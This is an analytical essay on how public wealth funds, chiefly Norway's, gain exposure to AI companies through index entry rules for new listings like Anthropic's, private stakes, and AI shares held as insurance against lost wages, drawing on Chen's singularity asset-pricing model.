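The first was xAI, which SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over in February. SpaceX listed in June, selling the public about 4 percent of the company for $75 billion, at a valuation near $1.75 trillion. A fund can't buy xAI without also buying the rocket and satellite businesses.

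Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The last private investors bought in at a valuation of $965 billion in May, so the valuation rose by more than half in six months, before any index fund could buy a share.

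Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. On 25 November they still closed below the $83 offer price, but by 3 December they had reached $121.04. According to MarketWatch, they rose nearly 50 percent in six trading days from their lowest close. An index fund has to buy when the index changes, whatever the price.

OpenAI is still unlisted. In May it was preparing to file and hoped to list in September, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He cited the work needed on safety and alignment, and the need to work out how the industry and governments can cooperate. The window for a listing is now 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), but that isn't a commitment, so a fund that wants OpenAI shares could be waiting for years.

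More companies may follow. When Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, projected the make-up of the world share market in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), it added estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) and Databricks (an American data company).

### How a new listing reaches an index fund

An index fund buys a newly listed company once the index provider adds it. Each provider sets its own rules for how long to wait and how many shares must be available. The available shares, called the free float, exclude those that founders or governments hold for the long term. They usually also exclude shares under a lock-up, an agreement by employees and early investors not to sell for some months.

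The rules for adding companies to stock indexes became a major issue in 2026 because SpaceX, which was huge and unprofitable, planned to go public by selling only a small fraction of its shares. Two index providers changed their rules to let such companies in sooner. The third, S&P, considered a change but decided against it.

| Index | Earliest entry for a very large company | Free float | Must it be profitable? |
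|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 and FTSE's global indexes | After 5 trading days | At least 5% of shares or votes within a year | No |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days, if among the 40 largest | No minimum, but a small float limits the weight | No |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months | At least 10% | Yes, over the past year and in the latest quarter |

FTSE Russell (2026) sets the five-day rule for its American indexes and measures a company's size by its freely tradable shares. According to its *Russell US Equity Indexes Fast Entry Market Consultation Results FAQ*, a company with a float below 5 percent can still get in if expiring lock-ups will bring it to 5 percent within a year. FTSE Russell also applies a fast-entry rule to its global indexes, which matter most to a public wealth fund because Norway's benchmark is based on them.

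S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided in June that size alone doesn't justify an exception to the S&P 500's entry rules, because its indexes already cover the American market well. SpaceX failed all three of the index's tests, according to Wealth Professional's *S&P holds firm on profitability and locks SpaceX out of the 500*. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) cites analysts who don't expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027. So a fund's choice between two indexes of large American companies could determine whether it owns a trillion-dollar AI developer for a year or more.

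Once the waiting time has passed, a company's free float, the shares that can trade, affects how much of it a fund buys. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at the offer price, and they were worth about $119 billion on 3 December. If those are the only shares that count as free float, a global index weights Anthropic at $119 billion, although the whole company is worth $1.58 trillion. A fund that holds 1 percent of every company's free float would then own about $1.2 billion of Anthropic, compared with $15.8 billion if all the shares could trade.

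The Nasdaq-100 gives more weight to companies that have sold few of their shares. It normally weights a company by the value of all its listed shares, but since May 2026 no company can count for more than three times its free float. Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a $1 trillion company that has sold 6 percent of its shares. Its float is worth $60 billion, so the index counts it as a $180 billion company and gives it a weight of about 1 percent. Funds with $600 billion that follow the index would buy $6 billion of its shares, a tenth of the float. On the same assumption as before, Anthropic would count for about $356 billion, less than a quarter of its full value.

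A small float also makes index funds compete for few shares at a time that everyone knows in advance, so traders can buy before them and sell to them at a higher price. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank Berenberg that index funds would buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic in the first month. The research firm Intropic estimated their purchases at 29 percent of the shares sold in the offering. Anthropic was due to enter the Russell 1000 on 11 December and the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, a slightly longer wait after its debut than SpaceX had, and Berenberg expected the delay to ease the squeeze a little. A public fund whose managers may deviate slightly from the benchmark can avoid some of the problem by buying in the offering, if the underwriting banks allot the fund any shares.

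Some critics worry that an index commits a fund to too much AI. In June, Gullestad (2026) reported in *Varsler at KI-bobla vil sprekke* that Audun Myhra Bergwitz, an adviser at the campaign group Attac, had warned that Norway's fund could soon be heavily invested in the biggest AI companies just as a bubble bursts. The small float reduces this danger at first, at least for the newly listed developers, but the danger grows as lock-ups expire and the index weight rises. If Anthropic's float went from 7.5 to 60 percent of its shares at the December price, the fund in the example would have to buy another $8.3 billion. The sellers would mostly be the company's employees and early investors, who know the business far better than an index fund does.

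### Buying before the listing

Funds that don't want to wait for AI companies to list can buy shares in them directly, and the Gulf states and Singapore have done so on a large scale. MGX, an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round that October. Two months later, MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman invested in xAI. GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, and Qatar's fund bought into Anthropic in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. GIC then helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026 that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and MGX, Temasek and Qatar's fund also took part.

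Nine months after the February investors bought in, public buyers paid a price that valued the company at nearly four times as much, although new shares issued in between reduce the February investors' gain somewhat. This is the strongest evidence that an index-only fund misses some gains. But the evidence comes from a list of investments that turned out well in a boom, and some sovereign investments in unlisted technology companies have failed badly.

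Saudi Arabia's fund committed $45 billion to SoftBank's Vision Fund, which backed the office company WeWork. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Temasek spent about eight months checking the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before investing $275 million, all of which it wrote off in 2022. The investment was a tiny part of Temasek's portfolio, but the loss embarrassed Singapore's government. Such losses matter for a public fund because it has to explain its mistakes to voters.

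The first cost of private investment funds is their fees, often 2 percent of the money each year plus 20 percent of the profits. If such a fund earns 15 percent a year for five years, then 100 grows to 201 before fees. The yearly fee reduces that to about 184, and the manager's fifth of the profit reduces it to about 167, so the investor earns 10.9 percent a year. By comparison, running Norway's fund costs about 0.04 percent of its value a year. Large funds can avoid most of these fees by buying stakes directly, as GIC does, but then they need staff who can judge AI companies.

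Valuations are also hard to trust. Listed shares are priced continually while markets are open, but an unlisted share has only the price from the last funding round, which might be a year old and come with special conditions. Gee points out that many investments in AI developers depend on milestones or are really swaps of computing power for shares, and argues that the headline amounts overstate how much new cash the developers get. He also questions their revenue figures, since developers tend to extrapolate a year's revenue from about four weeks of sales. Gee made these criticisms before Anthropic's listing forced it to publish proper accounts, but they still apply to OpenAI.

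Shares in an unlisted company are slow to sell, because the owner has to find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. A listing would make them easier to sell, but a fund can't count on one. The mandate of Norway's fund has long let it buy shares in an unlisted company whose board intends to list, and in 2012 it put about $300 million into Formula One ahead of a planned listing in Singapore that never took place. If OpenAI's board formally declared an intention to list, the same rule might let Norway's fund buy in early, with the same risk that no listing follows.

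The last drawback is that the company decides who may invest. The most sought-after developers can turn money away, so a new investor is more likely to get offers from less sought-after ones. Limits on investment size can also be a problem. Gee wrote in April that the big sovereign funds were close to the most they could put into a single company. A fund that enters at this stage would pay prices set by much earlier investors, some of whom might want to sell.

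### Norway's review

Apart from that exception, the only unlisted assets Norway's fund can hold are property and renewable energy infrastructure. Norges Bank, the central bank, asked for permission to invest in unlisted companies in 2023, and the finance ministry refused the following year. In September 2026, Norges Bank raised unlisted assets again as an answer to the growing weight of a few AI companies in the share index.

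The bank argued that Norway's fund takes most of its risk in listed markets and holds less in unlisted assets than comparable funds. More unlisted assets would give the fund other sources of return and make it less dependent on the largest listed companies. The bank added that these holdings would take years to build up and would only make a difference on a large scale. It also wanted a thorough review of the drawbacks, including political risk, and broad support before going ahead.

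This is a good argument for diversification, but it has little bearing on AI. The unlisted assets that would best diversify an AI-heavy share index are toll roads, ports and ordinary businesses, which have little to do with AI. A stake in OpenAI would add to the fund's AI exposure, since OpenAI depends on the same chips and the same hopes for AI as the biggest companies in the index. So Norway has to decide whether it wants unlisted assets to reduce its exposure to AI or to gain a part of AI that the index leaves out. A fund can try to do both, but it should judge them separately.

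Private equity also raises a democratic objection. Teige (2026), in *Who Rules Norway's Oil Fund?*, points out that the fund's chief executive wants access to this market, where the public has fewer ways to see what it owns. The fund publishes all its shareholdings, and anyone can check their prices. It could publish its unlisted holdings too, but outsiders could not check their value.

### Buying computing power, supply chains and control

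Some proposals go much further than small stakes. Jacobine (2025) argues in *Lead, Own, Share* that states should use sovereign wealth funds to invest in computing infrastructure, its supply chains, and the leading AI developers. The paper considers strategic, stabilisation and savings funds, with ownership ranging from minority stakes to majority control. Jacobine's reason is that public ownership would let democratic states influence how AI develops as well as share in the profits, which regulation alone would not do.

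These aims suit different funds. A stabilisation fund needs cash in a slump, when a half-finished data centre is hard to sell. Supply chains are easier to invest in because their most important companies are already listed. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, which builds the machines for making them, are in global indexes, so a savings fund that tracks those indexes owns them without a special policy.

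A fund can also invest in computing power. In October 2025, MGX joined the investment company BlackRock and others in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Owning data centres gives a fund rent from whichever developer wins, which is attractive when the winner is unclear. But the chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive, and a fund that pays $100 for chips that last five years must earn $20 a year just to recover its money. The fund gains from AI only if computing power stays scarce, and a cheaper way of training models could hurt the data centre's owners while helping the developers.

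Almost no investor can afford control of an AI developer. Half of Anthropic would cost about $790 billion at the December price, which is a third of Norway's fund and more than eight times Alaska's, and a real bid would push the price up. Half of the shares also might not carry half of the votes, because founders often keep shares with extra voting rights. A minority stake is affordable, but an investor with 1 percent has little say in what the company does. Influence is therefore a weak reason for a savings fund to buy unlisted shares, and the reason that matters is the expected return after fees.

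## AI shares as insurance against lost wages

A fund that tracks a broad index already owns shares in most of the big AI companies, but it has a reason to own more of them as insurance against lost wages. If AI takes away a large part of workers' pay, AI companies will probably be making a lot of money, so the extra shares would pay out just when citizens had lost income. Investors usually own more of a company than the index does because they think it's underpriced, and a public fund has no special talent for spotting that. Shares bought as insurance don't need to be underpriced, just as fire insurance is worth buying even though the average customer pays in more than they get back.

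### Chen's model

*Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, turns this argument into a model. The "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total output but takes income away from ordinary households. Chen wrote the preface, a short outline and a set of tests. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the model, the calculations and nearly all the text. Chen picked the best of five drafts and fixed a few errors by hand. Solving the equations again gives the same central numbers.

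The model has two groups of people. A typical household trades listed shares, and its choices set their prices. AI owners also hold private AI equity, which the household can't buy. This equity includes founders' stakes and shares in companies that haven't listed yet or don't exist yet.

Suppose total consumption is 100 and the household gets 70 of it. Each year there is a small chance, p, of a singularity. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent to 150, but the household's share halves from 70 to 35 percent. The household then consumes 52.5, which is 25 percent less than before. AI companies' share of all dividends also rises, from 15 to 32 percent. Since total dividends grow by half too, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20 percent.

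The price of any share follows from this equation:

P = E[ β × (c′/c)^(−γ) × (P′ + D′) ]

Here P′ and D′ are next year's price and dividend, c′/c is the growth of the household's consumption, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The household's discount factor β is 0.96 and its risk aversion γ is 4. The middle term measures how much an extra dollar will matter to the household next year. If a singularity cuts consumption to 0.75 of its old level, that term is 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, so a dollar received then is worth more to the household than three dollars in an ordinary year. AI shares pay their largest dividends after a singularity, so the household will pay more for them today.

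The premium depends on the household being unable to buy private AI equity. If it could, it would own part of the AI that replaced its labor, and its consumption would rise by 50 percent along with everyone else's. A dollar after the singularity would then be worth only 1.5^(−4), or about 0.2, times as much to the household as a dollar before it. AI shares would still cost slightly more than others because their dividends would grow faster, but most of the premium would disappear. For the same reason, the premium should shrink a little whenever a developer like Anthropic lists its shares.

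The price-dividend ratio is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend. Chen's model gives these ratios, where extinction risk means the chance that a singularity kills everyone:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
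| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the paper's exact solution, investors who think there is a 1 percent chance of a singularity each year pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. The paper also contains a shorter formula, which assumes that the price-dividend ratio of AI shares stays the same after a singularity. But the next jump in AI dividends would be smaller, about 2.1 times instead of 3.2, so the formula gives prices that are far too high.

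Extinction risk makes AI shares less valuable because a dividend is worth nothing if nobody is alive to spend it. At a 1 percent chance of a singularity, raising the extinction risk from zero to 20 percent cuts the AI premium from 2.0 times to 1.7 times. No portfolio can protect citizens from extinction, so a fund should base its AI holdings only on the futures in which people survive and lose income.

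### Taxes instead of shares

In the model, the government can also tax AI owners after a singularity and give the money to the household. Some of the money is wasted, and the wasted fraction grows with the tax rate. In an extreme version, output grows tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax, with 27 percent of the revenue wasted, would then give the household 3.5 times its old consumption. In the milder version described above, the same tax would leave the household about 5 percent better off than before the singularity, instead of 25 percent worse off.

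If households could count on this tax, they'd have less need for insurance and AI shares would be cheaper. The tax is a serious alternative to a fund because the government wouldn't have to buy anything in advance. But the government would have to tax people who, in the extreme version, already receive 96.5 percent of all consumption and might have enough influence to block it. A country that imports its AI couldn't tax most of the owners. A fund that already holds shares doesn't depend on getting a tax passed, although it does depend on governments continuing to respect shareholders' rights.

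In Chen's model, a cautious enough household that couldn't insure against harm from AI would pay to block its development, even if AI were more likely to help the household than to harm it. Chen warns in the preface that this result is wrong as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out. If the result is right, sharing out AI's profits in advance could make people less hostile to the technology.

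### What the fund would gain

Chen's model explains what AI shares should cost, but not how many a fund should buy. The model fixes the household's loss at 25 percent, including whatever it earns on its shares, so holding more shares can't reduce the loss. The household also owns as many AI shares as it wants at the going price, so a fund investing for people just like it would gain nothing by buying more. This reasoning doesn't apply to wage earners who own no shares, the people most public funds are supposed to serve.

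Suppose citizens' future wages are worth 400 today and the fund is worth 100. The table shows how their total wealth changes in four futures if AI shares make up 25 or 50 percent of the fund. All the numbers are assumptions.

| What happens | Wages | AI shares | Other shares | Change with 25% in AI shares | Change with 50% in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces workers | −25% | +150% | 0% | −62.5 | −25 |
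| AI disappoints | 0% | −60% | −15% | −26.25 | −37.5 |
| AI displaces workers and shares crash | −25% | −60% | −15% | −126.25 | −137.5 |
| AI displaces workers but other companies get the gains | −25% | 0% | +40% | −70 | −80 |

The first two rows show the case for insurance. If AI displaces workers, citizens lose 100 in wages. The fund makes back 37.5 with 25 percent in AI shares and 75 with 50 percent. The larger holding loses another 11.25 if AI disappoints, but wages are then intact and citizens can better afford the loss. With about 44 percent in AI shares, the loss is about 35 in both outcomes.

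Doubling the AI holding gains 37.5 in the first row and loses 11.25 in the second. If these were the only two futures, doubling would pay off on average as long as the chance of displacement was above 23 percent. Citizens should also care about when the money arrives. With a risk aversion of 4, adding a little to a 25 percent holding is worthwhile if the chance of displacement is above 18 percent. At a 50 percent holding, displacement is the milder of the two outcomes, and the threshold is 25 percent.

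The last two rows show how the insurance could fail. In both, citizens lose their wages and the larger AI holding leaves them even worse off, by 11.25 if shares crash and by 10 if other companies get the gains. These losses are smaller than the 37.5 gained in the first row, but they come when people are already much poorer. So the case for a large holding depends on the first row being clearly more likely than the third and fourth.

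### What the insurance costs

If other investors are already buying AI shares for protection, the fund will pay for that protection through lower returns. Chen's equations imply that, with a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares return about 7.3 percent a year on average and other shares about 9.9 percent. AI shares return about 150 percent in the year of a singularity, but in ordinary years they return 5.8 percent and other shares 9.7 percent. After ten ordinary years, a fund that held only AI shares would have about 30 percent less than one that held only other shares.

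A minister would find that record hard to defend. Fire insurance also looks like a waste of money until there's a fire, but the homeowner has a contract that specifies the payout, and a fund that holds AI shares does not.

AI shares can also lose a lot of value without any change in wages. If investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, AI shares in the model would fall by 42 percent and other shares by 17 percent. If the estimate rose from 0.5 percent to 1 percent, AI shares would gain 71 percent. A fund that buys after a scare therefore pays a price that already reflects other investors' fear. If that price were so high that AI shares could gain only 50 percent from displacement, the break-even chance in the example would rise from 23 to 47 percent.

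It is hard to tell whether today's prices contain such a premium. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model, but the gap could also be because technology companies' profits grew faster.

So far AI shares haven't had the low returns expected of insurance. Borri and colleagues ranked companies by how strongly their share prices moved with worldwide use of AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by about 0.6 percent a week, which would compound to 37 percent a year. The gap was still 0.34 percent a week when they left out weeks in which leading developers released new models. In developed markets as a group, the gap was only 0.1 percent a week, and in emerging markets it was too small to distinguish from zero.

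One explanation for the gains in AI shares is that they are risky in the ordinary way, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. This would weaken the insurance argument, because AI shares would tend to fall when investors are already doing badly. The other explanation is that investors kept raising their expectations of AI, so the insurance was paying out. Two years of a boom are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and past gains on this scale are no guide to what a fund that buys now would earn.

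### Shares and jobs falling together

In early 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario in which AI succeeds and the stock market crashes anyway. Companies lay off office workers, and at first their profits and share prices rise. But laid-off workers spend less, so companies sell less and automate more to protect their profits, which eliminates more jobs. According to *Bullish on AI, Bearish on Everything Else*, a blog post about the scenario, American shares fall 38 percent and unemployment reaches 10.2 percent. The scenario is close to the third row of the table.

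Citrini called it a scenario, not a forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes the economist Anil Kashyap, who thinks the scenario has large organisations changing much faster than they plausibly could. Spending by the owners of AI, data centre construction and government payments to people could also replace some of the lost demand. But the scenario shows that AI profits can fail to rise when wages are lost, because the companies' customers include the workers who lose their jobs.

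In the scenario, AI shares rally first and crash later. A fund that sold some of its shares during the rally and paid out the proceeds would have protected people reasonably well, but if it had kept them all, its insurance would have been worth much less just as unemployment peaked.

AI could also succeed and hurt the companies that use white-collar labour, and investors have already seen some signs of this. Software shares fell to about a third below their 2025 peak, and IBM's shares fell 13 percent on 23 February. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially lower the value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent of the answers were "uncertain", 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. If the shares of such companies did fall, a fund with extra AI shares would do better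 than the index, because the index also contains the companies that lost value.

Ordinary employers might profit instead. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) points out that job cuts lower costs and raise profits, and reports the bank JPMorgan's estimate that AI will replace 15 percent of current jobs over the next 20 years. The employers who save on wages are spread across the whole index. In the returns data of Borri and colleagues, retailers had the most positive exposure to AI use of any industry. This case resembles the fourth row, and a fund that held only the index would already be insured against it.

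Shareholders have gained for decades as income has shifted away from workers. According to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), corporate profits have grown from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of national income since 1980, and restoring labour's 1980 share would add about $12,000 a year to the average American worker's pay. Globalisation and weaker unions probably explain a good part of this shift, so it's weak evidence about AI, but it's better evidence that a broad portfolio of shares can protect people when income moves from wages to profits.

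### Do AI shares rise when pay prospects get worse?

The fund needs a link between AI shares and the pay people can expect over the rest of their working lives. Nobody can observe expected pay directly, so the evidence comes from hiring, current pay and bond prices.

The hiring evidence mostly supports using AI shares as insurance against lost wages. Besides the drop in job advertisements described earlier, Borri and colleagues found that advertisements that didn't ask for AI skills grew about 5.2 percent more slowly at companies one standard deviation more exposed to AI agents, while those that did barely changed. The link came mainly from closed models, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell. Growth in the use of freely downloadable models predicted little about job advertisements. The models that seem to be replacing hiring are therefore the ones whose profits shareholders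 can own.

The evidence on pay mostly covers young workers. Research from IESE Business School, based on records of 138 million workers, found that starting pay at companies exposed to AI fell most for junior jobs and stayed flat or rose for senior ones (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also cites a Morgan Stanley report on second-quarter earnings, in which the profits of non-financial companies rose by $400.9 billion. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one have fallen more for Americans whose work is highly exposed to AI than for others. AI's earlier positive effects on their pay and hours have also weakened.

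These effects are much smaller than a 25 percent fall in the value of wages. Junior hiring can be weak for many reasons after a period of high interest rates, and workers who start on lower pay may catch up. So the evidence points in the direction the insurance argument assumes, but it gives little indication of how large a loss a fund would need to cover.

Bond prices show more directly what investors expect. Korinek thought interest rates might rise if investors came to believe in AGI. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around them. The fall averaged more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and rates stayed lower for weeks. It was concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI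 sooner.

One possible reason is that people who hold safe bonds respond to good news about AI by saving more, because they expect shareholders to collect the gains while their own incomes suffer. The extra saving pushes interest rates down. This is essentially the mechanism in Chen's model. It is also consistent with share prices. Borri and colleagues found that shares in the companies most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 percent over the five days around releases by leading developers.

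But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that have nothing to do with wages. Rich people who profit from AI might put their gains into safe bonds, or investors might expect AI to raise tax revenue, which would make government debt safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that interest rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of freely downloadable ones. Andrews and Farboodi's results, though, were similar when they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, both of which have published downloadable models.

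The split between open and closed models fits the insurance argument. A company's shareholders profit when it charges for a powerful model that it keeps to itself, but if anyone can download the model, more of the benefit goes to users and competitors, and ordinary households have less to fear. However, the evidence comes from only a few dozen releases, and many other things were moving bond markets in those years.

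A harder objection is that wages might rise even as AI shares soar. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises both output and wages, but raises output faster, so workers get a smaller share of a larger output. Wages fall only if AI can replace workers far more easily than existing estimates suggest. If wages rise, citizens don't need insurance against poverty, although they might still want a share of the profits, and a large AI holding would make them richer still. However, the estimates come from past technology, and wages fall in the same model if machines become perfect substitutes for people, which is the case that matters most for a fund.

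### Mission hedging

Philanthropists have had a similar debate. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) coined the term "mission hedging" for a charity's investment in companies whose activities it opposes. A foundation that fights climate change might own oil shares, so that if oil companies do unexpectedly well, it has more money when there is more damage to fight. The foundation deliberately takes on company-specific risk, which ordinary investors try to diversify away.

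Some donors worried about the dangers of AI have considered the same approach. Michael Dickens argued against it in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), mainly because AI shares are too weakly correlated with AI progress. Across American industries between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21, and it was 0.04 after removing the movement of the whole market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, hardly more than the S&P 500's 0.15. Dickens thought even a carefully built portfolio was unlikely to have a correlation above 0.5.

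A hedge with a correlation of r can remove at most r² of the variance, which is only 4 percent at a correlation of 0.2 and 25 percent at 0.5. The donor also gives up the return on a better diversified portfolio, which could use borrowed money to reach the same level of risk. If that portfolio earned 5 percentage points a year more, AI shares would have to do 5 points better than usual in a world of fast AI progress to break even. Dickens estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that donors shouldn't shift money towards mission hedging.

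These numbers are old and come from a time when AI was a small part of companies like Google. A correlation measured in ordinary years also isn't much use for judging insurance against a rare event. In the version of Chen's model where the event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a century of data might contain no evidence that AI shares protect anyone. The objection still matters, because a fund can't confirm the protection before it needs it.

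Dickens also compares the donor with a baker whose only cost is wheat and whose profit margin is 10 percent. A 5 percent rise in the price of wheat cuts the baker's profit by about half, so hedging against it is worth a lot. Hedging is worth less to a donor, whose money becomes only a little more useful when AI progress speeds up. Wage earners are much more like the baker. In the worked example, a 25 percent fall in wages costs citizens 100, as much as the entire fund.

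Dickens concedes that investors who can't borrow should probably do some mission hedging, because they can't use borrowed money to raise the return on a diversified portfolio. This applies to any public fund whose mandate rules out borrowing. The worry that buying AI shares speeds up AI is also weaker for small purchases of listed shares, because the money mostly goes to other investors rather than the company. It would matter more for a fund that bought stakes directly from developers.

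Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that the strategy suits foundations with a specific cause. According to the association's article, a university with broad educational aims would have no reason to hedge climate change with oil shares. A public fund that exists to smooth the state budget is more like the university, while one that parliament creates to protect people's incomes from AI is more like a climate foundation. The second fund has good reason to hold somewhat more AI stock than the index, but the weak evidence on prices, crashes and who will profit is a reason to stay far below the 120 percent that the simple portfolio rule gave for a country that AI hurts.

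## Norway's fund and the concentrated share index

Norway's fund owns technology shares worth more than 5,000 billion kroner, and it acquired most of them by following an index. The Ministry of Finance chooses the fund's benchmark, and Norges Bank keeps the portfolio close to it. When investors pushed up the share prices of AI companies, those companies became a bigger part of the benchmark and so of the fund. In February 2026 the ministry asked Norges Bank to assess this concentration. The bank replied on 1 September that the fund should accept the concentration, and published the figures behind its advice.

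### How the fund invests

The benchmark's target is 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. For the shares, the ministry starts with FTSE Russell's Global All Cap index and leaves out oil and gas producers and companies excluded from the fund on ethical grounds. In 2021 it also decided to drop the smallest companies and keep those that make up 96 percent of the market's value. Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) puts their number at about 7,300.

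The ministry then multiplies each region's weight by a set factor. The factors give North America somewhat less than its share of the world market, which the ministry defended in 2020 as a way to spread the fund across more countries. As a result, the benchmark is slightly less concentrated than the market.

The bank's managers can't stray far from this benchmark. The ministry caps the fund's expected relative volatility, a measure of how much its return is likely to differ from the benchmark's, at 1.25 percentage points a year. At the end of June 2026 the figure was 0.33, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). At that level, the fund's return should be within a third of a percentage point of the benchmark's in about two years out of three.

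Even if the managers used the full limit, they could change the fund's exposure to AI shares only slightly. Suppose the difference in returns between AI shares and other shares has a volatility of 25 percent a year. Moving 5 percent of the fund from AI shares to others would use up the whole limit, since 0.05 × 25 = 1.25. If AI shares then fell 40 percentage points more than the others, the fund would beat its benchmark by only 2 points. The finance professor Karin Thorburn, in DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026), says the managers have "almost no room to deviate". She approves of this because she thinks anyone who bets against the market is as likely to be wrong as right.

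Another rule keeps the fund near 70 percent shares. Suppose it has 70 in shares and 30 in bonds, and shares fall by 40 percent. Its shares are now worth 42, so it has to sell 8.4 of bonds to buy shares and return to 70 percent. If shares rise by 40 percent instead, it has to sell 8.4 of shares. The fund therefore buys shares after they fall and sells them after they rise, without anyone having to decide when. This matters most in a crash, when a government would be under pressure to sell.

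The fund's accounts for the first half of 2026 fit this pattern. Shares returned 13 percent. The fund put about 456 billion kroner net into bonds and only 13 billion into shares, but shares still grew from 71.3 to 72.1 percent of the fund.

The rebalancing rule applies to shares as a group, so it does little to limit the fund's exposure to AI. Suppose the fund has 20 in AI shares, 50 in other shares and 30 in bonds, and AI shares double while other prices stay the same. The fund is now worth 120, with 90 in shares, so it sells 6 in shares across all its companies to bring shares back to 70 percent. After the sale, AI shares make up 31 percent of the fund, up from 20 percent before the price rise.

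### AI exposure and the results of 2026

Technology companies made up 32.2 percent of the fund's shares at the end of June, or about 23 percent of the whole fund. Seven American companies account for much of this. In *The Great Distortion*, Jain (2026) found that Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla made up about 30 percent of the value of the 1,577 stocks in the fund's American filing for the end of 2025. American companies were a little over half of the fund's shares, so these seven were about a sixth of the fund's shares.

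The fund returned 9.4 percent in the first half of 2026, losing 1.9 percent in the first quarter and gaining 11.5 percent in the second. Its profit was 1,753 billion kroner, a half-year record. Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026) attributes 1,065 billion of that, about 61 percent, to technology shares. Ten companies accounted for 857 billion, and nine of them make chips or chipmaking machines. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC contributed the most, while Nvidia, the fund's largest holding, came ninth. An investor who held only Nvidia would have missed most of these gains, whereas the index included all ten companies.

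In the third quarter, when the fund lost 0.5 percent, energy companies rose most, while utilities and property companies fell as interest rates went up, according to NRK. The fund's value dropped by 670 billion kroner, of which 278 billion was an investment loss. Most of the rest came from a stronger krone, which makes foreign assets worth less in kroner.

On 6 November, Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported that the fund had lost more than $160 billion, or 8 percent, in just over four months, mainly on American companies. The fund was down only 3 percent in kroner at the end of September, so most of the fall probably came in October and early November. A loss of this size is not unusual, since Norges Bank Investment Management estimates the fund's yearly volatility at 11.1 percent.

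The fund owns a slightly smaller share of the big technology companies than of other companies. It holds about 1.5 percent of the average listed company but 1.28 percent of Nvidia, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). Zakomoldina reports in *The world's largest sovereign fund has cut stakes in U.S. bigtechs* that the fund reduced its stakes in the four largest American technology companies in the second half of 2025.

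This is weak evidence that the managers are worried about AI, because the ministry's regional factors also give the fund a smaller slice of North American companies. The difference is also small. At 1.5 percent, the Nvidia stake would be worth about $73 billion instead of $62 billion. If Nvidia's price halved, holding the smaller stake would reduce the fund's loss by about 0.2 percent of its value.

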